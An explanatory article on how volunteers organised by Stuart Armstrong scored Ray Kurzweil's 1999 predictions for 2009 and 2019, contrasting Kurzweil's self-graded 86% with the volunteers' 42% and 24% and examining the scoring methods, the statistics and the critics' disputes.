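# Stuart Armstrong's volunteer scoring of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

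## Kurzweil's predictions and the score he gave himself

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer, known first for a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and later for his forecasts about technology. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Viking published in January 1999, has a chapter of predictions for each of the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After 2009 had passed, Kurzweil reviewed his predictions for that year and judged 86% of them correct or nearly so. Volunteers who scored the same predictions for Stuart Armstrong rated them true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments.

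Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found the volunteers on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Armstrong was mainly interested in forecasts that nobody could check yet. Armstrong argued in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that when events have no precedent, even the choice of a formal model depends on an expert's judgement, and that a track record is better evidence about that judgement than credentials are. Several people had already rated Kurzweil's record online, but none of the ratings satisfied Armstrong.

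Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price, performance and capacity of information technology improve exponentially and predictably. *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) attributes this to feedback. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers used existing computers to design new ones. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then rapid, then levels off as the method nears its limit. By then investors are paying for a successor, which begins its own S-curve, and the successive curves add up to exponential growth. The rate of growth also rises, because success attracts money. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around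 1950 and about one year by 2004.

Kurzweil does not extend the law to everything. He wrote in 2010 that it remains unpredictable which company, project or technical standard will win. This matters for the scoring because his predictions for 2009 covered schools, disability, business, politics, the arts, war, medicine and philosophy as well as price and capacity. A forecaster can use an exponential curve to estimate roughly how much computing a thousand dollars will buy in ten years, but the curve is not much help in guessing people's habits, such as whether they will by then prefer dictating to typing.

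### What counts as a prediction

Kurzweil wrote the four chapters as descriptions of the future year in the present tense ("It is now 2009"), not as lists of forecasts, and a single sentence often holds several claims. In one, he writes that personal computers come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, which nobody would dispute, and that they are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry, which many people did dispute. An evaluator who splits that sentence gets one clear success and one disputed prediction, instead of a single disputed one.

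So someone has to decide where each prediction starts and ends, and the counts have varied. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 that October. Armstrong later had 172 statements scored.

The book also contains conversations between Kurzweil and a fictional woman from the future, and it is not obvious whether her lines count as predictions. In one, she says that bioengineered drugs have stopped most forms of cancer from being major killers, and Kurzweil answers that he had not been willing to predict that. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, criticized this passage in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* for letting Kurzweil both make the prediction and disown it.

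### The self-assessment

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when the book had made 108, and he gave his first score: 102 of the 108 (94.4%) were correct or soon would be. He sent only the totals and promised an analysis of each prediction.

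The analysis followed in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), a report of about 150 pages. Kurzweil quoted each prediction, graded it and argued for the grade. The report is dated October 2010, but he must have kept revising it, since he cites a Samsung announcement from that December. The two sets of totals compare as follows.

| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
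| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| About ten years off | 2 (2%) | grade not used |
| Wrong | 1 (1%) | 3 (2%) |
| All predictions | 108 | 147 |

The published 86% counts the top two grades, which together cover 115 + 12 = 127 of the 147 predictions (86.4%). Partially correct predictions get no credit, and they are the main reason the score fell from 94%. When the list grew by 39 predictions, the top two grades gained a net 25 and "partially correct" gained the other 14.

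Kurzweil graded a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He justified the grade by saying that he had made the predictions by decade, for 2009, 2019 and 2029, and had never meant them to be exact to the year. He also argued that his critics at the time had expected the predictions to come true decades or centuries late, or never, rather than a few years late.

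Kurzweil illustrated this with a bet he made in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would then win the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right.

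That defence is reasonable for a thirty-year forecast but weaker for a ten-year one, where two years are a fifth of the span. It also fits poorly with Kurzweil's own reason for forecasting, since he writes that he began studying trends because inventions mostly fail through bad timing. The grade was also partly a forecast, because in 2010 he could only expect the 12 late predictions to come true. In a March 2012 reply, excerpted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he defined "essentially correct" as having come true in 2010 or 2011, and the number was still 12.

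Kurzweil continued to cite the 86% score in an interview with Lev-Ram (2017), *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, and added that 78% of the predictions had been right "exactly to the year". This is a stronger claim than his defence that he had only ever been specific to the decade.

Predictions that came true late account for only 8 of the 86 percentage points in Kurzweil's score. Without them he would have scored 78%, so his tolerance about dates cannot explain most of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. More of the gap must come from how he interpreted the wording of his predictions.

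### How Kurzweil reads vague words

One of Kurzweil's predictions was that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a local network. He imagines someone sitting at a desk who might have a mobile phone, a digital camera, a music player or a wireless headset in their pockets. On the desk are a desktop or notebook computer, a printer and some communication devices. He writes that many of these contain more than one computer, so the total is already close to a dozen.

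He then turns to multi-core processors, chips that combine several processing units, and counts each core as a computer, so three gadgets with four cores each make a dozen. Kurzweil concludes that people will pass that number very soon, and he grades the prediction "essentially correct" rather than "correct". He deserves some credit for choosing the lower grade. But without the printer and the separate count for each core, the person at the desk has perhaps four computers on their body, and it's hard to believe that a reader in 1999 would have understood the sentence to include the printer.

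Kurzweil was less restrained about clothing and jewelry. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments, and he graded this "correct" by stretching the meaning of three words. He counted any device with a processor that serves an individual as a "personal computer", including phones and music players. He took "embedded" to include devices that people carry in shirt and jacket pockets, hang from belt loops or pin to a blouse, and cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as an example. He argued that "commonly" did not require most computers, or even most small ones, to be like this.

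Some of his examples fit the plain meaning of the prediction. Adidas sold a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole that adjusted the cushioning, and some hearing aids contained computers. Kurzweil also cites a market researcher's figure of about 500 million processors that went into wearable products in 2009, which is better evidence than phones carried in pockets. A phone in a jacket pocket is not embedded in the jacket, and if such devices count, the prediction was already coming true when he made it. Kurzweil recalls the portable computers of the 1990s as heavy and carried under an arm, but pocket organisers and the first smartphones date from the middle of that decade, as Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum about a similar claim.

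Kurzweil also sometimes uses the same term differently from one prediction to the next. To support the prediction that individuals primarily use portable computers, he cites the fact that laptops had begun to outsell desktops. Five pages later in his report, he assesses the prediction that most portable computers have no keyboards. Laptops would make that prediction false, but here he counts mainly music players, cameras, phones and game players as portable computers. The book gives him some support, because the passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. Even so, the meaning he used favoured his prediction in both cases.

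### The critics and Kurzweil's replies

Most of the public dispute was over readings like these. Anissimov, who otherwise seems to have admired Kurzweil, wanted him to admit plainly that some of the predictions had failed. Rennie went further. He thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and the rest had so many loopholes that hardly anything could refute them. He asked how many people had a dozen computers on them, and how many of those devices were networked beyond a phone and its earpiece.

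Kurzweil and Rennie also disagreed about Kurzweil's prediction that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use. Market figures can help settle this disagreement. In January 2010 Kurzweil told Anissimov that many if not most of the semiconductors then being made were three-dimensional. Rennie replied with a 2008 market survey, which projected that even in 2015 such devices would make up about a quarter of the memory market and about 6% of the rest. In the October report Kurzweil still calls the prediction true, but he now claims "most" only for image sensors and chips with tiny moving parts. He also cites a forecast that chips with one important kind of stacking would make up 6% of the overall market by 2015. Rennie seems to have the stronger case, unless a niche product counts as being in common use.

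Kurzweil's main countercharge was selection bias. He wrote that critics pick out his few failures, ignore his many successes and present the result as a verdict on all his predictions. One commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out nearly all of the others that Kurzweil counted as successes. He had a point, because a list of predictions chosen because they look wrong doesn't show how often he was wrong overall. But selection bias doesn't make any particular prediction on such a list correct.

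In a reply to Newsweek, which the Foresight Institute posted, Kurzweil conceded that deaf people were not yet commonly using portable machines to turn speech into text, though he expected such products soon. In the same reply, he defended his prediction that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, saying that IBM was building one that would start work in 2012. That is three years late, and past the 2011 limit he later gave for counting a 2009 prediction as "essentially correct".

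The argument resumed in March 2012, when Alex Knapp examined 12 of the predictions for 2009 in Forbes and wrote that the predictions were mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil repeated his totals and called the analysis biased even on those 12. In the book he had predicted that people would create most text by dictation, which Knapp called "not even close". Kurzweil, who had graded the prediction "partially correct", replied that people dictated messages to their phones all the time and that speaking to Apple's assistant Siri was also creating text. His examples show that dictation was common, but not that people used it to create most text.

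Kurzweil was more persuasive on medicine. Knapp had taken "bioengineered" to mean gene therapy, and Kurzweil objected that it also covered stem cell treatments for damaged hearts. He had graded his prediction about self-driving cars as wrong, but still protested that Google's had already covered more than 200,000 miles in traffic.

The New Atlantis sided with Knapp and warned that Kurzweil had cited a detailed report in his own favour without mentioning that he had written it. This is not quite fair, since he calls it "my report" a few paragraphs later in his reply. Kurzweil was right to answer the charge of picking and choosing by grading every prediction, but the underlying worry stands because he was the only judge.

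### Accuracy and calibration

The 86% is a measure of accuracy, the share of predictions that came true. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance is well calibrated if about 70 of them happen. Someone who is 99% sure of every prediction and right about 86% of the time is accurate but overconfident. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated with low accuracy, by giving each prediction a 42% chance and being right 42% of the time.

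Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions for 2009, so counting how many came true can't directly test their calibration. He wrote them in a flat present tense, which could reflect confidence or just the usual way of writing a scene set in the future. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had a similar difficulty with forecasts for the year 2000 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Many of these were so radical and specific that Open Philanthropy found it hard to imagine the two men expecting 90 to 95% of them to come true.

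## Scoring the 2009 predictions

Before asking volunteers to score the predictions, Armstrong scored a sample himself. In 2012 he counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the book's chapter on 2009, drew ten at random and graded each true, weakly true, weakly false or false. He gave no credit for near misses, because he held that an author who meant something different should have written it. He was lenient only about dates, giving predictions until the end of 2011 to come true because he suspected that Kurzweil had squeezed many of them into a ten-year format.

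In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong counted five of the ten predictions as true to some extent, four as false to some extent and one as impossible to classify. The successes included pocket-sized reading machines for blind people and the importance of computers in schools. Walking machines for paraplegic people had not arrived by 2009 and counted as a success only because of the extra time. The failures included the predictions that roads would steer cars and that people would dictate most text.

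Armstrong couldn't classify one paragraph, about an underclass that rising demand for skills had left behind. Kurzweil had written that people were still concerned about it, that its size appeared stable, and that public assistance and general affluence kept it politically quiet. Armstrong agreed that people were still concerned. The underclass had grown by relative income but shrunk by educational attainment. He didn't accept "stable" as a compromise between the two, because he thought a more detailed version of the claim would probably have turned out false. He saw almost no way to check the claim about politics.

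### What ten paragraphs can show

Ten paragraphs is a small sample, so Armstrong used Bayes' rule to work out how much it could support. Let p be the share of Kurzweil's 2009 paragraphs that would pass Armstrong's grading. He began with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the grading starts. If the underclass paragraph is false, the sample has five hits and five misses, and the probability of that result is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁵. If the paragraph is true, there are six hits and four misses, which gives p⁶(1 − p)⁴. Armstrong treated the two cases as equally likely, so the updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to their sum:

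p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴ = p⁵(1 − p)⁴ × [(1 − p) + p] = p⁵(1 − p)⁴

The term in square brackets equals 1, so the estimate depends only on the nine paragraphs other than the one about the underclass. The mean of this distribution is 6/11 (about 54.5%), slightly below the raw share of 5/9 because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half. The distribution is wide, with 90% of the probability between roughly 30% and 78%.

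Kurzweil's own figure of 86% is at the 99th percentile, so on Armstrong's grading there is only about a 1% chance that the true rate is that high. Armstrong then changed some of his grades in Kurzweil's favour to see whether this would make 86% plausible. He started with a paragraph about "virtual experience software", which he had marked weakly false after hesitating over whether ordinary video games counted.

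| Grades used | Posterior proportional to | Mean | Percentile of Kurzweil's 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's own | p⁵(1 − p)⁴ | 54.5% | 99th |
| Virtual experience paragraph also true | p⁶(1 − p)³ | 63.6% | 96th |
| Underclass paragraph also true | p⁷(1 − p)³ | 66.7% | 94th |
| One more false paragraph changed to true | p⁸(1 − p)² | 75.0% | 81st |

Two changes out of ten are already generous, but 86% still looks too high after them. The figure stops looking strange only after a third change, which Armstrong made for fun.

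This calculation accounts only for chance in which paragraphs were drawn. It takes Armstrong's grades as given, and someone who read the paragraphs as Kurzweil does would enter different numbers into the same formula. One of Armstrong's readers graded the same ten paragraphs and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%. This reader wanted every part of a paragraph to be basically right, whereas Armstrong would give a "weakly true" if most of it was.

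### The volunteers and their instructions

For the larger exercise, Armstrong cut the chapter into 172 short statements and asked other people to score them. He recruited on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about futurology. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine submitted scores.

The statements were often shorter than the predictions Kurzweil graded himself. Statement 20, for example, was "LUIs are frequently combined with animated personalities". An LUI, or language user interface, is a program that people operate by talking to it. In his 2010 report, Kurzweil treats that sentence as part of a five-sentence prediction, which he gives a single grade.

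Each assessor received a list of the numbers from 1 to 172 in a different random order and scored the statements in that order. Most assessors would not finish the list, and the chapter opens with computers, Kurzweil's own field, so someone who started at the beginning and stopped after ten statements would have scored only his claims about hardware. With a random order, even ten statements are a fair sample of the chapter. The assessors strayed from their lists three times, apparently by accident, and Armstrong kept those scores.

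Assessors scored each statement on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reprints the seven instructions that came with the scale. The instructions included assuming that a statement referred to the United States unless it named somewhere else, and that it had until 2011 to come true. Assessors also had to work through their lists in order, though they could score more statements than they had promised.

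The other five instructions were about how to read a prediction. Armstrong told the assessors that deciding what vague words meant was perhaps the most important part of their job. To interpret "routinely", for example, they were to ask what future they would have pictured if someone had told them in 1999 that people would "routinely" use mobile phones.

He also defined a prediction as something that lets a person make a profit. The assessor asks whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have ended up better off than someone who didn't. A brilliant prediction that nobody could have understood at the time therefore doesn't count. Some of Kurzweil's readings of his predictions are hard to defend under this test. Someone who believed in 1999 that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry might have invested in computerised rings and watches, but would hardly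 have guessed that the way to profit was to make jackets with more pockets.

Armstrong also told assessors not to give predictions the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask whether people in 1999 could have foreseen the actual outcome from the words alone. His example was the prediction "Two mighty towers will fall". It seems correct after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but before them it could have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

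This instruction probably lowered Kurzweil's score more than any other, because he often defends a prediction by pointing out what he didn't claim. He graded "Cables are disappearing" as correct, noting that he hadn't said they would be fully gone. He also graded as correct his prediction that students would get their learning materials wirelessly, because he hadn't said all learning materials. Both points fit the wording, but a reader in 1999 would surely have expected more than some wireless printers and some online coursework, and Armstrong's assessors were supposed to score the predictions against what that reader would have expected.

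Other instructions favoured Kurzweil. Assessors were not to mark a statement down for being trivial, partly because what looks obvious now may not have been obvious earlier. "Computers will get faster" would therefore count as true. Such a statement can pass the profit test even if everyone believes it, because the test compares someone who believes the statement with someone who disbelieves it, and a person who had planned in 1999 for computers to stop improving would have done badly.

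Assessors also had to score each statement separately from its neighbours. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and then that local roads were "still predominantly conventional". One assessor marked the first claim false and the second true, and said afterwards that the second seemed only trivially true. Both scores were correct under the instructions. Kurzweil therefore got one success and one failure for the paragraph, which Armstrong had earlier scored as a single failure.

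### What the nine assessors found

The nine assessors made 531 assessments, an average of 59 each (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*).

| Score | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, true | 146 | 27% |
| 2, weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| 3, cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| 4, weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| 5, false | 172 | 32% |
| Total | 531 | |

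The number of "false" assessments equals the number of statements by coincidence. The top two rows total 228 of 531 assessments, a combined true share of 42.9%. The published 42% appears to come from adding the rounded shares of 27% and 15%. The two "false" rows total 46%. Excluding the undecided assessments raises the true share to 48%, so Kurzweil was right a little less often than he was wrong. The assessors were fairly decisive, with about 60% of their scores at one end of the scale or the other.

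These are shares of assessments, so a statement scored by five people counts five times as much as one scored by one person. Each statement received about three assessments on average, and since the lists were in random order, there is no obvious reason why easy statements would have received more than hard ones.

The uneven workload was a bigger worry. Olivia Schaefer scored all 172 statements, supplying 32% of the assessments, while the least active assessor scored 10. If Schaefer had been unusually harsh or lenient, her scores would have skewed the published figure.

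Armstrong checked this by calculating each assessor's percentages separately and averaging the nine sets, so that everyone counted equally. The results changed by only about one percentage point. If the other eight assessors broadly agreed with each other, that shift would mean Schaefer's combined true share differed from theirs by around five points, which is not much for judgements of this kind.

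The check would not reveal a bias shared by all nine assessors. They came from two online communities with a strong interest in technology, and they knew whose predictions they were scoring because the instructions named Kurzweil. Armstrong thought it impractical to hide this from people who would be searching the web for answers. Readers also can't follow most of the assessors' reasoning. Only about a quarter of the assessments came with comments, and Armstrong didn't publish those because some were very informal and he thought the assessors would be uncomfortable. Kurzweil's report is much easier to dispute because he gives his reasons for every grade.

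### The Youtopia scoring

Malo Bourgon organised a second scoring at the same time on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Roughly five people took part and made 204 assessments, of which 171 were first opinions and 33 were second opinions. The first opinions covered every statement except number 20, which was somehow missing from the list.

They were much harder on Kurzweil. Their combined true share was 30%. They rated the prediction false or weakly false in 57% of their assessments, and false in 41%.

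Armstrong and colleagues consider the Youtopia exercise less rigorous because it was neither blinded nor randomised. "Blinded" presumably means that the nine main assessors didn't see one another's scores, since they knew the predictions were Kurzweil's. On Youtopia, people could post a second opinion beside an existing score, so they could evidently see the earlier scores. One reader of the raw data had the impression that the second opinions agreed fairly well with the first, and that the nine main assessors disagreed more among themselves. Some of the agreement on Youtopia may have come from seeing the first opinions.

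The Youtopia volunteers also chose which statements to score, but they covered nearly all of the 172 rather than just their favourites, and almost exactly once each. In that respect, their result is closer to a share of statements than the main result is. Their choices could still have had a subtler effect if they picked statements they already had strong opinions about.

These volunteers also were not told to follow the order of a list, which did not apply to them, or to score each statement separately from the ones around it. Without that second instruction, a volunteer might reasonably have marked the line about conventional local roads as false because it belongs to a picture of the future that was false. That could account for some of the gap between 30% and 42%, but how much is unknown.

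The gap may also just reflect who happened to volunteer, since one group had about five people and the other nine. It is a reason not to treat 42% as a precise measurement, though both groups gave scores far below 86%.

### One prediction scored both ways

Kurzweil predicted twice that most text would be dictated. In the part on computers, he writes that people create the majority of text with continuous speech recognition, software that transcribes normal fluent speech, and in the part on education he writes that "most textual language is created by speaking". Both passages appear in Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder* (2009), a blog post that reproduces much of the chapter.

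Kurzweil's 2010 report gives the two versions different grades. He grades the first "partially correct". He argues that pocket-sized devices lack convenient keyboards, so there is demand for dictation, and that a dictation app had become one of the most popular free iPhone programs in December 2009. He concedes that most text is not dictated, but expects dictation to become more common. Sixteen pages later, he grades the second version "wrong". He cites the same app and the millions of people who use its desktop equivalent, and again concedes that most text is not dictated, though he thinks it might be within ten years. His evidence and concession are nearly the same in both places.

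An assessor who followed Armstrong's instructions would have had little reason to grade the prediction "partially correct". "Majority" is one of the less ambiguous words in the chapter, and a reader in 1999 would have taken it to mean more than half. Someone who believed the prediction might have put their savings into dictation software and never learned to type, and they would have regretted at least not learning to type. The popularity of an app is irrelevant, as is what might happen in ten years. Armstrong had graded the paragraph false in his own check. He had never seen anyone dictate a document of any length, and he cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, against Kurzweil's further claim that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers.

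The two methods give nearly the same result here. Neither "partially correct" nor "wrong" counts towards Kurzweil's 86%, so he too recorded the prediction as a miss, and did so twice.

The 42% includes predictions that assessors rated "weakly true", but Kurzweil's 86% excludes those he called "partially correct". On spoken interfaces, Armstrong's "weakly true" was more favourable than Kurzweil's "partially correct". If Kurzweil had counted his partial successes, he would have scored 144 out of 147, or 98%, so the gap between his scoring and the assessors' is probably larger than the gap between 86% and 42%.

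Lateness can't explain the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the assessors', because the assessors also allowed for it. Armstrong's two-year grace period gave Kurzweil much of the leeway he had given himself by grading late predictions "essentially correct".

In the paragraph with the second dictation claim, Kurzweil also predicted that students of all ages would typically own a thin, tablet-like computer weighing less than a pound. He graded this "essentially correct". He cited a 2006 survey in which 97% of college undergraduates owned a computer of some kind, pointed out that smartphones were light enough, and wrote that the main remaining shortfall was weight, since an iPad weighed a pound and a half. Armstrong allowed the two extra years and still marked the paragraph weakly false. He thought only smartphones fitted the description, and no more than half of American teenagers had one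 in 2011.

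## Scoring the 2019 predictions

In April 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's chapter on 2019. He divided it into 105 statements and again asked for volunteers on LessWrong. Forty-six people gave him a working email address, and 34 of them sent back scores. He published the results that May in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

These assessors each scored far more of the list than the earlier ones had. Twenty-four of them scored all 105 statements, and the group made 3,078 assessments in total, about 91 per person. Each statement received an average of 29 scores, compared with three in the 2009 exercise, so one unusually harsh or lenient assessor could no longer change the result much.

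Armstrong presented the distribution as a chart. The 2019 percentages below come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101% because of rounding. A LessWrong reader put "false" at 50% instead of 52%, but Armstrong's remark that more than half of the predictions were "strongly wrong" fits the higher figure better.

| Score | 2009 statements | 2019 statements |
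|---|---|---|
| 1, true | 27% | 12% |
| 2, weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| 3, cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| 4, weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| 5, false | 32% | 52% |

The combined share of predictions rated true or weakly true fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019. Nearly all of the change was at the two ends of the scale. The same reader had guessed the result before looking at the new chart by shifting the 2009 distribution towards "false", but the guess was still too generous to Kurzweil. The reader later suggested a simpler description, that most of the predictions had failed completely and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the other four grades.

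### Counting statements instead of assessments

The 12% in the top row is a share of assessments. In *Futurist Predictions* (2022), the blogger Dan Luu complained that people had misread it as a share of predictions, and he called the pooled total "a nonsensical number". He objected that assessors had skipped statements as they pleased, which gave some statements more weight than others, and that adding up everyone's votes doesn't show how many statements the group as a whole considered true.

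Skipped statements make little difference here. Twenty-four people scored every statement, so each had between 24 and 34 scores, and none could count for more than about 1.4 times as much as another. Armstrong also found that leaving out the four assessors with gaps in their lists did not change the results to two significant figures.

Luu is right that the pooled total isn't a count of true statements, but that count depends on the rule for combining each statement's scores into one verdict. Luu averaged the scores for each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, which leaves only three true statements. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022), a reply on LessWrong, tried several rules on the same data.

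| A statement is true if | Statements | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| its mean score is below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| its median score is 1 | 6 | 6% |
| its mean score is below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| its most common score is 1 | 14 | 13% |

According to the reply, Luu's rule gives too much weight to a few outliers. Statement 47, about cochlear implants, got more 1s than any other score, but so many people gave it a 4 or a 5 that its mean was about 2.5. They probably understood "very effective" and "widely used" differently, or hadn't looked up how many people have the implants.

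Averaging also pulls statements away from both ends of the scale. By Luu's rule, only 32 statements, about 30%, were false, even though 52% of the assessments rated a statement false. A critic who uses the rule to cut Kurzweil's successes from 12% to 3% should accept that it also reduces his clear failures.

### How far the assessors agreed

Armstrong measured disagreement about each statement by the standard deviation of its scores, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. If everyone gives the same score, the standard deviation is 0. If half the assessors give 1 and half give 5, the average is 3, every score is two points away from it, and the standard deviation is 2. If all five scores are equally common, the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4.

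The standard deviation of the assessors' scores for each statement averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements, and the highest was 1.7. Armstrong called this a medium tendency to agree. If the assessors had drawn their scores at random from the overall distribution in the table, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5, so they were clearly responding to the same things.

One reader used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of scores that would account for most of the variation. The strongest combination explained only 14% and the next 11%, so no single divide, such as one between hardware and social predictions, seems to explain the results.

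When Armstrong issued the instructions, another reader warned that someone would forget that 1 meant true and use the scale backwards. This almost certainly didn't happen among the 24 people who scored everything, because they all gave a 5 to the same five statements.

### The clearest and the most disputed statements

Those five were the only statements on which everyone agreed, and all concerned virtual presence or touch. Kurzweil had predicted that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images (statement 51), and that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically present or a projection (55). The other three were about an "all-enveloping tactile environment", a system that reproduces the sense of touch over the whole body. He expected it to be widely available and fully convincing (59), popular for medical examinations and sex (62), and often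 preferred even when a human partner was nearby (63). He wrote, in a passage of the book quoted in the forum thread *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, that the system would match or exceed the resolution of human touch and simulate temperature and moistness as well as pressure.

Three of these five failures come from one missing technology, so they are not independent. If nobody sells a convincing tactile environment, doctors can't use it and couples can't prefer it. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had raised the same problem with the 2009 scoring. Splitting the passage into separate statements would have helped Kurzweil just as much if the technology had arrived.

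The assessors rated statement 83, "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue", the most accurate, with a mean score of 1.3. It was easier to get right because it claims much less than the paragraph on the underclass in the 2009 predictions, which Armstrong had been unable to grade. Armstrong still defended it, saying that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

He was more impressed by statement 82, which had a mean of 1.4. Kurzweil predicted that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, and that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record practically every move they made. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of this prediction as wrong. That version combines the privacy claim with a claim that all public places and workplaces would be constantly monitored, which he thought was true only of some public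 spaces in some countries.

Statement 37 was the most disputed, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Kurzweil predicted that computation would be "everywhere", so a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". Armstrong thought people might have disagreed about the meaning of "everywhere" and "rarely", or about which students to consider. The timing may also have contributed, since schools had just closed and children without computers were missing lessons. The second most disputed was statement 16, that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks, which Armstrong considered simply false.

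More than 46% of those who scored statement 20 chose "cannot decide". In it, Kurzweil wrote that it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. One reader called this a blindingly obvious fact rather than a prediction, because anatomists had known it for a century or more, and suspected that Kurzweil had included it only to lead up to the next sentences. Armstrong replied that he had extracted everything Kurzweil phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial. Under his instructions, an obvious truth should have scored 1, so the undecided assessors were presumably unsure of the neuroscience or of what "fully recognized" meant.

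### Comparing 2009 with 2019

Before giving the results, Armstrong asked readers whether a longer period would let trends overcome noise or give more things a chance to go wrong. The drop from 42% to 24% suggests that more went wrong, but changes in the method may explain part of the drop.

The 2019 predictions had no grace period. Armstrong told assessors to count a statement as true only if it was true in 2019, whereas a prediction for 2009 could come true as late as 2011 and still count. He could hardly have allowed the same two extra years in April 2020, but the difference matters because late successes accounted for 8 percentage points in Kurzweil's own scoring of his 2009 predictions.

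The instructions were also shorter. Armstrong had asked the first assessors to imagine what a reader in 1999 would have expected, and to consider whether that reader could have profited. In 2020 he asked people to rely on their intuitive understanding of ambiguous words. He also put context in square brackets before certain statements, and assessors were to read this context but not score it.

The two exercises also used different assessors. On the 2009 statements, the main assessors and the Youtopia volunteers had differed by about 12 percentage points, and the drop between the two exercises is 18 points. The change of assessors could explain much of that drop, although the 2020 group came from the same community as most of the main 2009 group and was nearly four times as large. The Youtopia volunteers' 30% is still above the 24% for 2019, so it is more certain that the score fell than how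 far it fell.

Armstrong had told assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely, and one reader noticed that the pandemic had turned both predictions from false to true within months. Another reader thought they would have failed even if the pandemic's effects had counted, because Kurzweil was describing normal life, not an emergency.

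A further comment was that such predictions are hard because it is easier to foresee what technology will allow than what people will choose. For about ten years, people had been able to hold most of their meetings online but hadn't wanted to. If Kurzweil had been given two more years, the COVID-19 pandemic might have made several more of his predictions come true, though his reasoning had nothing to do with it.

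### Late or wrong

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 may still come true later. Participants in a forum discussion had suggested that his predictions for 2009 mostly described the world of 2019, and Armstrong considered two explanations. If Kurzweil is about ten years early, most of the 2019 predictions should be true in 2029, but if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be true in 2039.

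The 2009 predictions can't show which explanation is better. Kurzweil made them in 1999, so a constant ten-year delay and progress at half speed would both make them come true in 2019. The explanations give different dates only for his later predictions. With a constant delay, the predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029 and those for 2029 in 2039. At half speed, they would come true in 2039 and 2059.

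One reader gave the constant delay a 15% chance and half speed 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. Armstrong doubted there would be a consistent pattern, and expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some wrong. He also noted that many of the statements, once true, will stay true. The score should therefore rise over time unless progress stops or there is a disaster, so a higher score in 2029 would not be enough to confirm either explanation. For that, most of the statements would have to be true by then.

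Kurzweil predicted an expected lifespan of more than a hundred years by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) reports that the American figure was 78.9 years and had been falling. According to Luu, life expectancy in the United States was rising by about 0.2 years per year around the time Kurzweil was writing. At that rate, the prediction would come true about a century late.

A commenter who looked through the 2019 predictions in 2020 thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much more accurately. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes had not appeared. Apps that transcribe and translate ordinary conversation had become usable, but only in the previous few years. If that is right, no single correction to Kurzweil's dates will work for the whole chapter.

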